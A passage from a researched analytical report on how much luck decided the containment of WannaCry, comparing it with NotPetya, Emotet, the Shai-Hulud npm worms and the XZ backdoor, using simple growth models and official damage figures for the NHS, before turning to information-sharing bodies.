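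Attackers soon tried to knock the domain offline by flooding it with traffic. The first flood came from machines infected with Mirai, malware that had earlier cut many users off from Netflix and Amazon by overwhelming a company that looked up the sites' domain names. More floods followed, including one on Saturday, after the team had worked all night. Neino told Congress in June that the attacks had been constant. Nobody has identified the attackers, who had nothing obvious to gain, since ransom payments went to the worm's creators.

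Kryptos Logic kept the server up. It ran sinkholes for hundreds of botnets, so it expected floods of traffic and had built up its capacity, though it had not foreseen how many different attackers there would be. The firm gives much of the credit to a colleague of Hutchins's known as 2sec4u, and thanks the hosting company OVH for coping with the Saturday flood. Amazon and Cloudflare, which sells protection against such attacks, offered their services free later in the week, when the worst was over. For the first two days, every unpatched machine that could reach the domain relied on a small private firm's servers for protection from the worm.

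Kryptos Logic kept the domain after the emergency and later moved its hosting to Cloudflare for protection. According to TechSpot's *WannaCry still lies dormant on thousands of computers*, the domain received more than 17 million connections in one week in late 2018, from over 630,000 addresses in 194 countries. Jamie Hankins of Kryptos Logic, whom Mackenzie credits with Hutchins for the original registration, said the domain prevented about 60 million encryptions in June 2019. These figures count connections, and a single machine can make many. Even so, the domain was plainly still stopping the original worm from running on many computers two years later.

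### Warnings, recovery tools and an unusual patch

Hutchins stayed up on the Friday night to pass the sinkhole's records to the FBI and to Shadowserver, which warned victims outside Britain. The NCSC used the records to warn victims in Britain. Neino called this the largest success of the response, though an incomplete one, and complained that nobody had given organisations clear instructions.

None of this helped people whose files the worm had already encrypted. Three researchers who knew one another online gave some of these victims a chance to recover their files. Adrien Guinet worked for Quarkslab, a security company in Paris. Benjamin Delpy worked on the problem at night, after his day job at the Banque de France, according to Fortune (2017). Suiche tested the results and published the technical details.

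Guinet's idea relied on the kind of arithmetic that Conficker's author had used for signatures. The public number N is the product of two large primes, p and q. Anyone who knows both primes can compute the secret number d, because e × d must leave a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). WannaCry had generated the primes on the victim's computer, and they could remain in its memory for a while afterwards. Guinet's tool, Wannakey, searched the memory for them. It needed to find only one to rebuild the key, since dividing N by p gives q.

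Wannakey was for Windows XP. Delpy used the same method in a second tool, Wanakiwi, which msuiche reported also worked on Windows 7. Windows 7 support mattered greatly because more than 97 percent of the detections in Mackenzie's figures came from that system. When Kryptos Logic exposed test machines to WannaCry, the Windows XP machines resisted infection over the network, and some crashed.

The tools still helped only a minority. Restarting the computer erased the primes, and many victims had probably restarted their machines on the first day. Other programs could also overwrite the primes at any time, and victims had to act before the worm's one-week deadline. Silicon UK's *Researchers Release WannaCry Decryption Tool* quotes Guinet as saying users would "need some luck". The researchers released Wanakiwi on Friday 19 May, as the first deadlines were running out. Europol, the European Union's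 police agency, tested it and confirmed that it recovered data in some circumstances.

Microsoft dealt with the flaw that WannaCry exploited. It no longer supported Windows XP, Windows 8 or Windows Server 2003, except for customers with special contracts, so most people using them had not received the March patch. On the day of the outbreak it released the patch to all of them, a step that Microsoft's *Customer Guidance for WannaCrypt attacks* (2017) calls "highly unusual". Judging by Kryptos Logic's tests, the patch prevented more crashes than ransom demands on Windows XP. But EternalBlue was public, and another worm might have used it more effectively on those machines. On 22 May Microsoft updated its free removal tool to delete WannaCry, so Windows Update could clean machines whose owners did not know they were infected.

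## How much of WannaCry's containment was luck

Registering WannaCry's domain stopped most new copies of the worm from doing damage, but this happened about six and a half hours after the outbreak began. By then many hospitals in England's National Health Service (NHS) had lost the use of their computers. Auditors, officials and academics later measured the losses, and their figures help to show how much harm registering the domain later would have allowed.

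### The damage in England

The UK National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found that WannaCry affected at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals, ambulances and mental health services. The worm locked computers at 34 of them. The other 46 reported disruption without infection, often because they had shut down their email and other systems as a precaution. WannaCry also locked computers at 595 GP (family doctor) practices and eight other organisations. Five hospitals had to send some emergency patients elsewhere.

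NHS England, which coordinated the response, knew of 6,912 cancelled appointments. That figure left out follow-up visits, so NHS England used the usual ratio of follow-ups to first appointments to estimate a total of 19,494. Nobody recorded how many appointments GPs cancelled or how many ambulances went to other hospitals. At least 139 patients had an urgent appointment for possible cancer cancelled. No trust reported harm to patients.

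The cost took longer to establish. In February 2018 senior health officials told MPs that working it out would burden hospitals and change nothing. Amyas Morse, head of the National Audit Office, remarked that it was "quite convenient that it has proven not to be practical", according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018). The Department of Health and Social Care's *Securing cyber resilience in health and care* (2018), published that October, put the total at £92 million. Of this, £19 million was for lost patient care, assuming that WannaCry disrupted 1 percent of care for a week. Another £72 million was for restoring systems over the following weeks, which the department estimated from only a few anecdotal reports.

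Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019), in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, used hospitals' own patient records instead. They compared the change in activity at infected trusts that week with the change at other trusts, to remove fluctuations common to all hospitals. Infected trusts admitted about 6 percent fewer patients a day, saw 6 percent fewer in their emergency departments, and cancelled some 13,500 outpatient appointments over the week. The lost activity was worth £5.9 million at standard NHS prices (95 percent confidence interval £3.6 million to £8.2 million). Deaths in emergency departments did not detectably change, though the researchers call mortality a crude measure of harm.

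The two totals conflict less than they seem to, because most of the £92 million is technical work, which Ghafur and colleagues did not try to cost. Their study also leaves out GPs. Their £5.9 million may even overstate the value of the care that the NHS as a whole failed to provide, since activity across all trusts was close to normal and neighbouring hospitals probably treated some of the patients that affected hospitals could not. But recovery was clearly expensive, since one large London trust, Barts Health, estimated its own costs at £4.8 million, including outside experts. The hospital activity figures are the most reliable of these numbers, and the £92 million is mostly an educated guess about technicians' time.

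### How many computers worldwide

Global counts are much less reliable. *Lessons learned review of the WannaCry Ransomware Cyber Attack* (Smart, 2018) cites a Europol figure of more than 230,000 infected computers within a day. A month later the usual figure was about 300,000, but Neino of Kryptos Logic put it at one to two million, according to *WannaCry hackers just getting started, former federal CISO says* (Davis).

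These people were probably counting different things. Victims could report only the infections they noticed, while Kryptos Logic's sinkhole records also included copies that had quit silently. But those records list internet addresses, and hundreds of computers in an office may share one address.

The largest figure in circulation is an estimate of what the domain prevented. By mid-June 2017, Kryptos Logic had blocked more than 60 million infection attempts, which it thought might represent 10 to 15 million systems, according to Health Data Management's *WannaCry infected more systems globally than initially reported*. At a US House Science Committee hearing (2017), Representative Darin LaHood described these as "unique worldwide systems infections and reinfections". That cannot be right as worded, because a reinfected machine is still only one unique system.

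Even a perfect count of the machines that contacted the domain could overstate or understate the number it saved. Without the domain, ransom notes in the first days would have alerted many owners, who would have unplugged or patched their machines, so the count includes some machines that would have escaped anyway. But it leaves out the machines that would have been attacked by the copies that quit. Nobody has good enough data to say which error is larger.

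### What nobody had arranged

The domain check was the biggest piece of luck. No defender put it there, and LaHood was right to call it the hackers' mistake.

Defenders had nothing else ready that could have stopped the worm that afternoon. Rob Shaw of NHS Digital, the health service's technology agency, told MPs that antivirus companies had finished updating their products by the end of the weekend. By Sunday evening 3,486 GP practices, somewhat under half, had applied the necessary patches. These measures took about two days, and in that time even a worm that doubled only every four hours would have doubled twelve more times.

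The worm's starting time was also a matter of chance, and it seems to have favoured the United States. Hutchins registered the domain at about 10 a.m. in New York and 7 a.m. in California, when many American offices had barely opened. *Witness says good luck may have spared U.S. in WannaCry outbreak* (McCarty, 2017) quotes Leo Scanlon, a security official at the US health department, as saying that "in part, it was probably good luck" that American health systems suffered less. About 7 million of the 60 million blocked attempts came from the United States, so the country did have machines to infect. But WannaCry did not need anyone at the keyboard, so an early hour protected only machines that were switched off or away from the office network. A start eight hours later might have spared Europe and hit America harder, so the timing affected who suffered at least as much as it affected the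 number of victims.

The day of the week also mattered. The attack came on a Friday and most GP practices close at weekends, so technicians had two days to repair machines before Monday's patients arrived. The timing also meant finding staff at short notice, because NHS England's IT team had no on-call arrangements and people came in voluntarily.

### What somebody had arranged

Before the outbreak, Hutchins was already routinely registering such domains, and Kryptos Logic already had sinkhole servers. Leovy (2017), in *Pulling the plug on huge hacking*, writes that Neino, who had co-founded the firm eight years earlier with $120,000, "had been waiting for something like WannaCry". The firm paid for this preparation, and no public plan relied on it.

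The British government also helped, through the sharing platform that alerted Hutchins. He credited the government's programme with information that helped identify the malware. Without the platform, he might have learned of the attack from the television that evening. His involvement was also less of a coincidence because everyone else who read the platform got the same warning, although the government had not arranged for any of them to act on it.

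Microsoft's patch was probably the most valuable preparation. It came out almost two months before the attack, so Shaw was wrong when he told MPs that WannaCry was a "zero-day attack", meaning one that uses a flaw before a patch exists. He also said that more than two thirds of trusts had applied the patch or had firewalls that protected them.

RMS, which models disasters for insurers, estimated that WannaCry cost the world economy $0.5 billion and would have cost $3 billion if nobody had found the kill switch, according to Insurance Times. RMS put the cost at $3 billion to $6 billion if the worm had struck two months earlier, before the patch had spread. According to Bermuda Reinsurance Magazine's *Convergence 2025*, CyberCube, a competitor, put the cost without the early patch at $2 billion to $4 billion. By these estimates, the early patch reduced the damage about as much as the kill switch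 did.

Both firms have something to sell, and even the cost of the real outbreak is uncertain. Johansmeyer (2026), in *Rewriting History*, describes the economic impact of past cyberattacks as a gaping hole in the literature. Still, the modelled figures are useful for checking vaguer claims. Days after the outbreak, RMS (2017) wrote that without a patch or a kill switch the event would have been "many orders of magnitude" larger. Its later estimates imply a factor of 6 for the kill switch and at most 12 for the patch, which multiply to at most 72, less than two orders of magnitude.

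### If Hutchins had not been there

Several other people were investigating WannaCry that afternoon. Kafeine had a sample before Hutchins did. The Talos analyst was looking for a sample, and would have seen the worm contact an unregistered domain if Hutchins had not just registered it. Huss published his finding about the domain within about three and a half hours of the registration.

Other researchers quickly registered the new versions' domains, but their speed is weaker evidence than it looks, because by then the whole field knew what to search for.

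There is also evidence that the domain could have stayed unregistered for longer. Infected machines had been requesting it for more than six hours, and security companies across Europe and Asia had been at work for most of that time, but nobody had bought it. Kafeine had a copy of the worm and apparently had not registered the domain either. Anyone who found the name in the code would still have had to decide to buy it, and an employee of a large firm might have wanted permission first.

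A crude calculation makes use of that wait. Suppose that researchers willing to register the domain come across it at random, at a constant average rate, and that the first took 6.6 hours. The best estimate of the rate is then one per 6.6 hours, and the chance that a second person registers it within *h* hours of the first is

1 − e^(−h/6.6)

This gives a 41 percent chance that someone else would have registered the domain within three and a half hours, and an 84 percent chance within twelve. The estimate rests on a single observation, which is weak evidence, and it is probably too pessimistic because far more people were studying the worm at 4 p.m. than at 9 a.m. Someone else would most likely have registered the domain that same evening, so Hutchins's presence saved a few hours, perhaps as little as one.

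### The price of an hour

A few hours can still be expensive. The growth model gives the number of infected machines *h* hours after 3 p.m. as

I(h) = N / (1 + (N/I₀ − 1) × 2^(−h/T))

where I₀ is the number already infected at 3 p.m., N is the number of vulnerable machines the worm could reach, and T is the doubling time early in the outbreak.

This estimate uses Europol's 230,000 for I₀, although some of those infections probably came later. For N, it uses a low value of one million and a high value of ten million, the bottom of Kryptos Logic's range. JD Supra's *U.S. House Holds Hearing on WannaCry* cites testimony to Congress that the worm infected 7,000 computers in the first hour. Growth from 7,000 to 230,000 in the next 5.6 hours means one doubling every 67 minutes. Smart's timeline gives a similar rate for the NHS, with four trusts reporting attacks just after 1 p.m. and 16 by 4 p.m.,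 or a doubling every hour and a half, though reports lag behind infections. The fast case below uses a doubling time of one hour, and the slow case uses four hours because the worm may already have infected the networks that were easiest to reach.

In the slow case, N/I₀ − 1 is 3.35. After an hour's delay, the last factor is 2^(−1/4), or 0.84, so 262,000 machines would be infected, 32,000 more than at 3 p.m.

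| Delay in registering the domain | Extra machines, slow case (T = 4 h, N = 1 million) | Extra machines, fast case (T = 1 h, N = 10 million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 32,000 | 220,000 |
| 3.5 hours | 124,000 | 1.9 million |
| 12 hours | 475,000 | 9.7 million |

The one-hour figures differ by a factor of seven, and uncertainty about the infection count could widen the gap. If a million machines were already infected at 3 p.m., an hour's delay in the fast case would have added about 820,000 infections. The bottom right figure is almost certainly too high, because many owners would have switched their machines off overnight and internet providers would have blocked the port. WannaCry also attacked whole local networks at once, so it spread in bursts that a smooth curve does not capture. Even so, the slow case suggests that a three-and-a-half-hour delay would have increased the outbreak by half.

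The effect this would have had on English hospitals is harder to estimate. Smart told MPs that perhaps 21 more organisations would have suffered "in the worst case". These were the trusts whose systems contacted the domain after it went live but locked no one out. The National Audit Office lists another 71 organisations, including GP practices, that did the same. Some of these 92 organisations were only testing their connection, so fewer may have been infected. But 92 is not an upper limit on the harm, because the copies that quit also did not spread to other trusts.

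At the average loss Ghafur and colleagues found, 21 more infected trusts would have lost about £3.6 million of activity. They estimate a loss of £35 million if every trust had been infected. That estimate scales up the losses from the real outbreak, when most hospitals could still take in their neighbours' patients. They acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened if hospitals had been unable to do so.

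The regional pattern of infections is one hint that timing protected some places. Of the 34 infected trusts, 29 were in the north of England or in the Midlands and east. NHS England believes that the worm reached those regions early in the day, before the domain was live, and that their security was no worse than elsewhere. If so, trusts in London and the south were just as vulnerable and were lucky by a few hours.

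### What the official reviews said

The health department had a plan for a cyberattack, with roles for national and local bodies, but had never tested it locally. Smart told MPs that this was "purely timing", because WannaCry struck before a planned test. As a result, some trusts called NHS England during the attack, while others called NHS Digital or the local police. Many could not use email, so staff shared information over WhatsApp on their own phones, which by all accounts worked well.

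NHS England declared a major incident at 4 p.m. and, according to the National Audit Office, decided at 6:45 p.m. to lead the response. Both official reports say that the researcher activated the kill switch that evening, but it had been working since the afternoon, although people did not learn what the domain did until the evening. The worm's spread had therefore passed its turning point before NHS England declared the incident, and nearly four hours before it decided to lead the response. NHS staff did a great deal to keep emergency care going and repair machines, but they had little to do with stopping the outbreak.

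A tested plan could have reduced the disruption at the 46 trusts without reported infections. The National Audit Office found that some of them shut down systems on their own initiative because central advice came too late. That was sensible given what they knew, but an infected trust that cut its internet connection would also have cut its computers off from the kill-switch domain, so the worm could have encrypted more of them. Nobody could have warned trusts about this before the evening, and the plan included no way to warn them afterwards.

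The reviews are harsher about prevention. NHS Digital had told trusts in March and April to install the patch, but it had no power to make them, and the department had no formal way to check whether they had. Every infected organisation had machines that were unpatched or too old for a patch. Properly managed firewalls would have protected these organisations anyway. Before the attack NHS Digital had inspected the security of 88 trusts, and none had passed. By February 2018 it had carried out 200 inspections and still no trust had passed, though Shaw said the standard was high and some trusts had failed on patching alone.

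Politicians called the outcome lucky. The Public Accounts Committee wrote in *Faster action needed on lessons of WannaCry attack* (2018) that "the NHS was lucky", because the attack came on a Friday afternoon in the summer and somebody found the kill switch fairly quickly. The worm in fact started on a Friday morning in May. In Washington, Representative Don Beyer told the House Science Committee, "We were lucky that a solution was found quickly". Smart and the National Audit Office wrote more neutrally that the damage would or could have been worse without the researcher who found the kill switch.

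### A narrow escape or a normal day's work

Ghafur and colleagues also call it "fortuitous" that the kill switch was discovered on the same day. The case for this view is strong if it refers to the worm's design, because this part of the outcome depended on the attackers' mistake. Without the domain check, containment would have depended on patches, antivirus updates and blocked ports, which needed days, and nobody had prepared anything faster.

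The speed of the discovery depended less on luck. Once the check was in the code, several capable people were likely to find it, because private firms paid them to take apart new malware and they could learn where to look from a public platform. The research community was working much as it usually does, and luck changed the timing by only a few hours.

The NHS had no agreement with Kryptos Logic and no say in whether the firm's servers stayed online. If the worm had not included a domain check, the NHS would have had to rely on its own defences, but many trusts had not installed the patch, some had not configured their firewalls, and the NHS had not rehearsed its response plan.

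## 2017 to 2026: later outbreaks with and without a convenient off switch

WannaCry's domain was an unusually convenient weakness. Defenders have since found weaknesses in several other large attacks, but some could protect only one machine at a time, one worked only while its finders kept it secret, and others required a company to act.

### NotPetya, June 2017

NotPetya appeared on 27 June 2017, less than seven weeks after WannaCry. The attackers had broken into the servers of Linkos Group, a small family firm in Ukraine, and sent out the worm in an update to the firm's M.E.Doc software. It then spread with EternalBlue, as WannaCry had, and with Mimikatz, a tool that extracts passwords from a computer's memory, so installing Microsoft's patch was not enough to keep it out. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand but contained no code for unlocking files. Malicious Life, a podcast by the security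 firm Cybereason, describes it as the most expensive outbreak in the world.

Amit Serper, who worked for Cybereason in Boston, told the podcast how he found a way to protect a machine from NotPetya. He heard about the attack on the car radio while visiting his parents in Israel. He specialised in Apple's operating system and had only a Mac with him, so he could read NotPetya's code but not run it. Windows programs can end themselves by calling a standard function, and Serper checked every place where NotPetya called it. Near the start, the worm looked in the Windows folder for a file with a certain name and called the function to quit if it found one.

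The file name did not appear in the code, because NotPetya looked for a file with the same name as its own. Serper's copy had a random name, so he asked on Twitter what the original was called. After about an hour he learned, with help from another Israeli researcher, Ido Naor, that it was "perfc". He posted instructions and asked people with Windows machines to test them. For two hours people sent him contradictory results, and some accused him of lying, before several confirmed that the file worked.

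In a press release, Cybereason called Serper the first person to discover a "killswitch" in NotPetya (Cybereason, 2017). Serper more cautiously called it "a temporary workaround" in a tweet the same day, quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Boston security researcher discovers 'vaccine' for Petya ransomware*. According to SC Media, Hutchins dismissed the talk of a kill switch as "nothing more than PR" because a real one would have to work remotely. Other researchers had found the same fix, and one wrote a small program that created the required file automatically.

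The growth model shows why Hutchins's distinction matters. If administrators put the file on a share *v* of the vulnerable machines before the worm arrives, the rate of spread falls from β to (1 − *v*)β, and the doubling time rises from T to

T/(1 − *v*)

If a worm spreads by random contact, protecting one machine in ten lengthens its doubling time by only 11 percent, and protecting half of them makes it twice as long. This model is only a rough guide to NotPetya, which did not rely on random contact alone. A company with central management software could copy the protective file to thousands of computers at once, but only if its staff had heard about it and those computers still worked. The file did nothing for a machine that was already infected. Serper posted his instructions roughly three hours after he started work, and by then the worm had shut down transport systems in Ukraine and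 reached other countries.

Serper at first assumed that the check stopped NotPetya from infecting a machine twice, which was the purpose of the faulty check in the Morris worm. He later read in Andy Greenberg's book *Sandworm* that investigators had found the file on uninfected machines. The attackers, whom several governments identified as Russian, had put it there to protect computers they wanted to keep using. They could easily install the file by hand because they needed to protect only a few machines, but defenders had to install it by hand on all the others.

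### Emotet, 2020

Publishing the NotPetya fix carried little risk, because the worm did most of its damage before its creators could have released a changed version. Publicizing a flaw in Emotet was riskier. Emotet was a group of three botnets that spread by email, stole victims' messages and installed other criminals' malware. Its operators updated it regularly, so if they learned of a flaw, they could remove it from every infected machine.

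In early February 2020, Emotet's operators released a heavily rewritten version. Within about 48 hours, James Quinn, a researcher at the security firm Binary Defense, found a way to crash it (Quinn, 2020, *EmoCrash*). The new version chose a file name for itself on each computer and saved that name in the Windows settings, under a label computed from the disk's serial number. Anyone who knew the serial number could create that entry before Emotet did.

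Quinn first tried leaving the entry empty. Emotet then saved itself as ".exe", which Windows could not run. This stopped the malware but left files that somebody had to clean up. He then filled the entry with 832 bytes of data, more than Emotet could handle, so the program crashed before it installed itself. Code Red had exploited the same kind of flaw in web servers. The crash also left two records in the computer's log, which administrators could use to tell that Emotet had been there.

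Binary Defense began distributing the tool on 12 February, with strict instructions not to post it publicly. The security firm Team Cymru helped pass it to response teams around the world, and the team at the University of Frankfurt fixed a problem with Windows 7. Binary Defense saw at once that the discovery had to stay secret, according to a press account quoted in Schneier on Security's *Vaccine for Emotet Malware*. Quinn also submitted the flaw to the official catalogue of software vulnerabilities as a joke, and was relieved when it was rejected, because an entry would have been public.

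The tool kept working until 6 August, 182 days after Quinn's first version, but Emotet's operators sent no spam between 7 February and 17 July while they worked on their software. So the tool protected machines against Emotet's full operation for only about 20 days. It was still useful during the pause, when several organisations used it to find infections they already had.

An update in April had nearly stopped the tool from working. Emotet began installing itself differently, but it still checked the old settings entry to remove earlier copies, so it crashed after installing itself but before it could contact its operators. The August update deleted the old code. Quinn reports no sign that the operators had discovered the tool, so they may just have been removing outdated code.

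The operators' mistake was lucky, but Quinn was studying each new version as part of his job, and response teams already had private channels for sharing what he found. Because the tool was kept secret, organisations outside these networks could not get it, and they probably included some of the least protected. The botnet survived until the authorities took it down in January 2021, and according to Malpedia, a reference site on malware, it reappeared that November.

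### Shai-Hulud, September 2025

Programmers build software largely from packages, which are bundles of code written by other people. The main source of JavaScript packages is npm, an online library owned by the code-hosting company GitHub. The Shai-Hulud worm spread by stealing tokens, the password-like strings of characters that programs can use to publish new versions of a package on its maintainer's behalf.

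When a developer installed an infected package, a hidden script ran automatically and searched the computer for tokens and passwords. If it found an npm token, it added itself to up to 20 packages that the token's owner could publish and released new versions of them, which other developers then installed. The worm also posted the stolen passwords in a public project on GitHub. Unlike Slammer and WannaCry, it could spread only when an infected package was installed, but automated systems install many packages without anyone watching.

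Charlie Eriksen of the Belgian security firm Aikido told Krebs on Security (2025) that the first infected package appeared on 14 September 2025 at about 17:58 UTC. Two security firms disagree about who noticed first. Socket's *Malicious update to @ctrl/tinycolor on npm is part of a supply-chain attack* (2025) names Daniel dos Santos Pereira, who flagged suspicious behaviour in a package with 2.2 million weekly downloads. StepSecurity credits a user called franky47, who warned people on GitHub. Socket's automatic scanner found the worm in more than 40 other packages. The number of infected packages had reached 187 by 16 September and later rose to about 500.

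GitHub could remove infected packages without asking each maintainer. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) describes how it deleted more than 500 of them and blocked uploads that contained recognisable parts of the worm. A small extension of the growth model explains why this works. Suppose the packages of one compromised maintainer infect ρ other maintainers per hour, and GitHub removes them after τ hours. The number of maintainers that each one infects is then

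R = ρτ

The outbreak grows if R, the average number of maintainers each infected maintainer goes on to infect, is above 1, and dies out if R is below 1. For example, if an infected maintainer infects another every four hours while the malicious packages are up, R is 1.5 when packages stay up for six hours and 0.75 when they are removed after three. GitHub can therefore end an outbreak by removing packages faster, even if no infected computers are cleaned.

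*Shai-Hulud* (ramimac, 2025) reports that the attackers also made the mistake of sending stolen data to a free web service that accepted only 100 requests, so their collection address soon stopped working. This was minor luck, because the worm did not need the address to spread and the stolen passwords were also publicly visible. On 23 September, when the worm was nine days old, the US government's cybersecurity agency published an alert, CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), which referred readers to reports by GitHub and private security firms.

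### The second wave and what GitHub could not remove

GitHub announced stricter rules for publishing packages, and npm planned to cancel its older tokens on 9 December. A second version of the worm appeared on 24 November, and Eriksen learned of it that morning from automatic alerts. In *Shai Hulud Launches Second Supply-Chain Attack*, he suspects that the attackers wanted to use the old tokens before npm cancelled them.

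This version could infect up to 100 packages per token. If it found no GitHub token on a computer, it searched GitHub for tokens it had stolen from other victims and used one of those. If that also failed and it had no npm token, it tried to delete the user's files. It would therefore have been risky for GitHub to take down every page of stolen tokens while the worm was still spreading, because on some newly infected computers the worm would then have found no token and started deleting files.

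Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) counts 796 infected packages in 1,092 versions. Eriksen first detected the worm at 03:16 UTC, and Datadog saw the last new infected package at 18:00, so it spread through npm for less than 15 hours. The software company Postman had 17 infected packages, and the last of them stayed up for about six hours, according to Chehab's *Root Cause Analysis* (2025). The attackers had again been careless. The worm needed two files to work but sometimes copied only the first, which Eriksen thought limited the damage.

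Infections continued after the packages were removed. Wiz's *Snipping the Long Tail of Shai-Hulud 2.0* tracked the public projects in which the worm posted stolen data. More than 25,000 appeared on the first day, and then 100 to 200 a day for a month. Over 90 percent of the later projects came from an infected code-editor add-on that developers download from OpenVSX, a separate site. OpenVSX had withdrawn the infected version, 1.0.1, on 26 November and gone back to 1.0.0. But editors update only to a higher version number, so those that already had 1.0.1 kept it.

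Wiz, a security firm, reported this to the add-on's developers on 23 December. The developers released a clean version, 1.1.0, the next day. Editors installed it automatically, and within days only a handful of new projects were appearing. This was close to a remote off switch, but only the developers could use it, and a month passed before anyone told them it was needed. Most of the remaining late infections came from companies that kept their own copies of npm packages and had not deleted the infected ones.

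GitHub also had no control over passwords for other companies' services. By 28 December more than 90 percent of the stolen GitHub and npm tokens no longer worked, but about half of the stolen keys to cloud accounts still did. On 25 December the cryptocurrency company Trust Wallet reported that thieves had taken $7 million through a malicious update to its browser extension. It later said the theft was likely related to Shai-Hulud, which had stolen the credentials for publishing the extension.

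### Successors in 2026

Versions of the worm kept appearing in 2026. Unit 42 (2026), the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, describes two campaigns in April, one using the Shai-Hulud name. On 11 May a group called TeamPCP infected more than 170 packages on npm and PyPI, Python's equivalent library. Expel's *Mini Shai Hulud* (2026) explains that this version took over projects' automatic publishing systems and used them to produce valid tokens. Unit 42 also reports that on 1 June attackers used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to infect at least 32 of that company's packages. Sonatype's *Mini Shai-Hulud npm Attack* (2026) counts 2,225 infected versions in a wave that began on 4 August, about twice Datadog's figure for November.

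GitHub was changing npm during the same months. According to GitHub (2026), maintainers have been able to require a person's approval before a new version goes live since May. In June, GitHub began locking important accounts for 72 hours after a change of email address, and announced that the next major version of npm's software would not run installation scripts by default. Since July, its tool for suggesting updates has waited three days before recommending a new release. This delay lowers ρ in the formula above, because it gives GitHub time to remove an infected version before many projects see it.

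In September 2025, Nicholas Weaver, a researcher at the International Computer Science Institute, called for a person to approve every release, telling Krebs on Security that this would throttle such attacks before they could spread. GitHub made the approval step optional, presumably because thousands of projects publish automatically. The security firm GitGuardian (2026) found that attackers had since learned to use the newer publishing method that GitHub recommends in place of long-lived tokens. GitHub can still remove infected packages centrally, but it must do so again with every wave.

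### Two discoveries by accident

Attackers can also plant malicious code in a package without making it copy itself. Two such cases, though not worms, show how much can depend on one person noticing a fault.

XZ Utils is a set of file-compression programs included in many Linux systems. Its releases of late February and 9 March 2024 contained a backdoor, a hidden way in, that affected SSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely. The attackers had disguised much of the code as test files. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) and the discoverer both describe another part that was missing from the project's public source code and appeared only in the finished releases, so somebody who read the public code would have seen nothing wrong.

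Andres Freund, a software developer, found the backdoor in XZ by chance. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), he wrote that he had noticed "a few odd symptoms" over several weeks. SSH logins were using a lot of processor time, and a tool that checks how programs use memory was reporting errors. Retellings usually mention only a half-second delay in logins. Freund first suspected that somebody had tampered with the copy of XZ in Debian, the version of Linux he was using, but then traced the problem to XZ itself. He published his findings on 29 March, about a month after the first malicious release.

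Freund had help once he knew what he had found. According to a reply he quoted later that day, many others had contributed, and private feedback had improved the wording of his warning. The security community was ready to deal with the backdoor but had not found it. Freund caught it early because he was running Debian's development version, which gets new software before most servers do. Judged by what would have happened without each man, Freund's discovery owed more to luck than Hutchins's did. Several people were already studying WannaCry when Hutchins registered its domain, but nobody else is known to have been close to exposing the XZ backdoor.

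In March 2026 attackers compromised LiteLLM, a package that lets programs use many AI models through one interface. A developer reportedly noticed because the malicious code crashed the machine it was running on. If so, a bug in the attackers' code led to the attack's discovery, much as the Morris worm's runaway copying had in 1988.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Chokepoint | Finder | Prepared or chance | Result |
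|---|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, 2017 | One domain | Hutchins | Routine work, but the attackers' mistake made it possible | Most new infections became harmless |
| NotPetya, 2017 | A file on each machine | Serper and others | Chance, with improvised testing | Protected some machines, did not stop the outbreak |
| Emotet, 2020 | A settings entry on each machine | Quinn | Attackers' mistake, planned search and distribution | Protected users of the tool until an update |
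| Shai-Hulud, September 2025 | Packages on npm | Individual users, then scanners | Mostly prepared | GitHub removed more than 500 packages |
| Shai-Hulud, November 2025 | Packages on npm, then an add-on | Scanners, then Wiz | Mostly prepared, helped by an attackers' mistake | New packages stopped within a day, infections continued for a month |
| XZ Utils, 2024 (not a worm) | The malicious releases | Freund | Chance | Exposed after about a month |
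| LiteLLM, 2026 (not a worm) | The malicious releases | Reportedly a developer | Reportedly chance | Exposed |

WannaCry is the only case in which an outsider acting alone could disable most new infections, for a few pounds and without anyone's permission. GitHub had similar power over Shai-Hulud, but it owned npm and employed people to protect the registry. In most of these cases the attackers made mistakes that helped defenders, which is not very surprising because malware has bugs like other software.

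### The rescues people remember

Cases like these are a poor guide to how often luck decides the outcome, because people remember dramatic rescues. As an invented example, suppose 10 of every 100 attacks end through a lucky discovery, and the public hears about nine of those 10 but only nine of the other 90. Luck would then have ended half of the attacks the public knows about, but only a tenth of all attacks.

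Routine successes are easy to find. Days before Shai-Hulud appeared, attackers tricked npm maintainers with fake login emails and put malware into at least two dozen packages. Krebs on Security mentions in passing that defenders quickly contained the attack. Dan Lorenc, co-founder of the security firm Chainguard, said in Decipher's *GitHub aims to improve npm security after malware campaigns* (2025) that attacks on package libraries had happened "almost every week", and that people took Shai-Hulud more seriously because of what it stole. Quinn's tool worked for six months before the public could learn of it.

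Publicity also changes who gets the credit. Serper's employer announced that he was the first in the world to find the fix, though others had found it too, and two firms named different people as the discoverer of Shai-Hulud. Crediting one person makes the story easier to tell but exaggerates how much the outcome depended on that person.

Unnoticed failures distort the record in the other direction. If backdoors like the one in XZ are exposed only by accident, each with probability *q*, then there are on average (1 − *q*)/*q* hidden backdoors for every known one. If *q* were one in five, there would be four. Nobody knows the real value of *q*, and it probably falls as attackers test their code more carefully. Freund found the XZ backdoor because it was slow, and a faster one might still be in use.

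## Information-sharing bodies, their funding and the legal position of helpers

Hutchins learned of the attacks on hospitals from a government-run platform, Quinn sent out his Emotet tool through private channels between response teams, and Freund announced the XZ backdoor on a public mailing list. Somebody had set up each channel in advance. The Conficker volunteers had relied far more on people they knew personally, and most of those who briefed the government said they got nothing back.

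Since 1998 governments and companies have built information-sharing bodies, standing organisations through which they exchange warnings about attacks. These bodies can pass on a warning within minutes but find it harder to persuade companies to supply warnings. Several have come close to losing their funding.

### From the 1998 directive to the Collaborative

In May 1998 President Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 63, on protecting services such as banking, electricity and telecommunications. Private companies owned most of this infrastructure, so the directive encouraged them to set up an information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC. It suggested modeling the center partly on the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which exchange information widely with doctors and hospitals. The directive described a single center, but banks founded their own in 1999, other industries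 did the same, and the United States eventually had more than two dozen.

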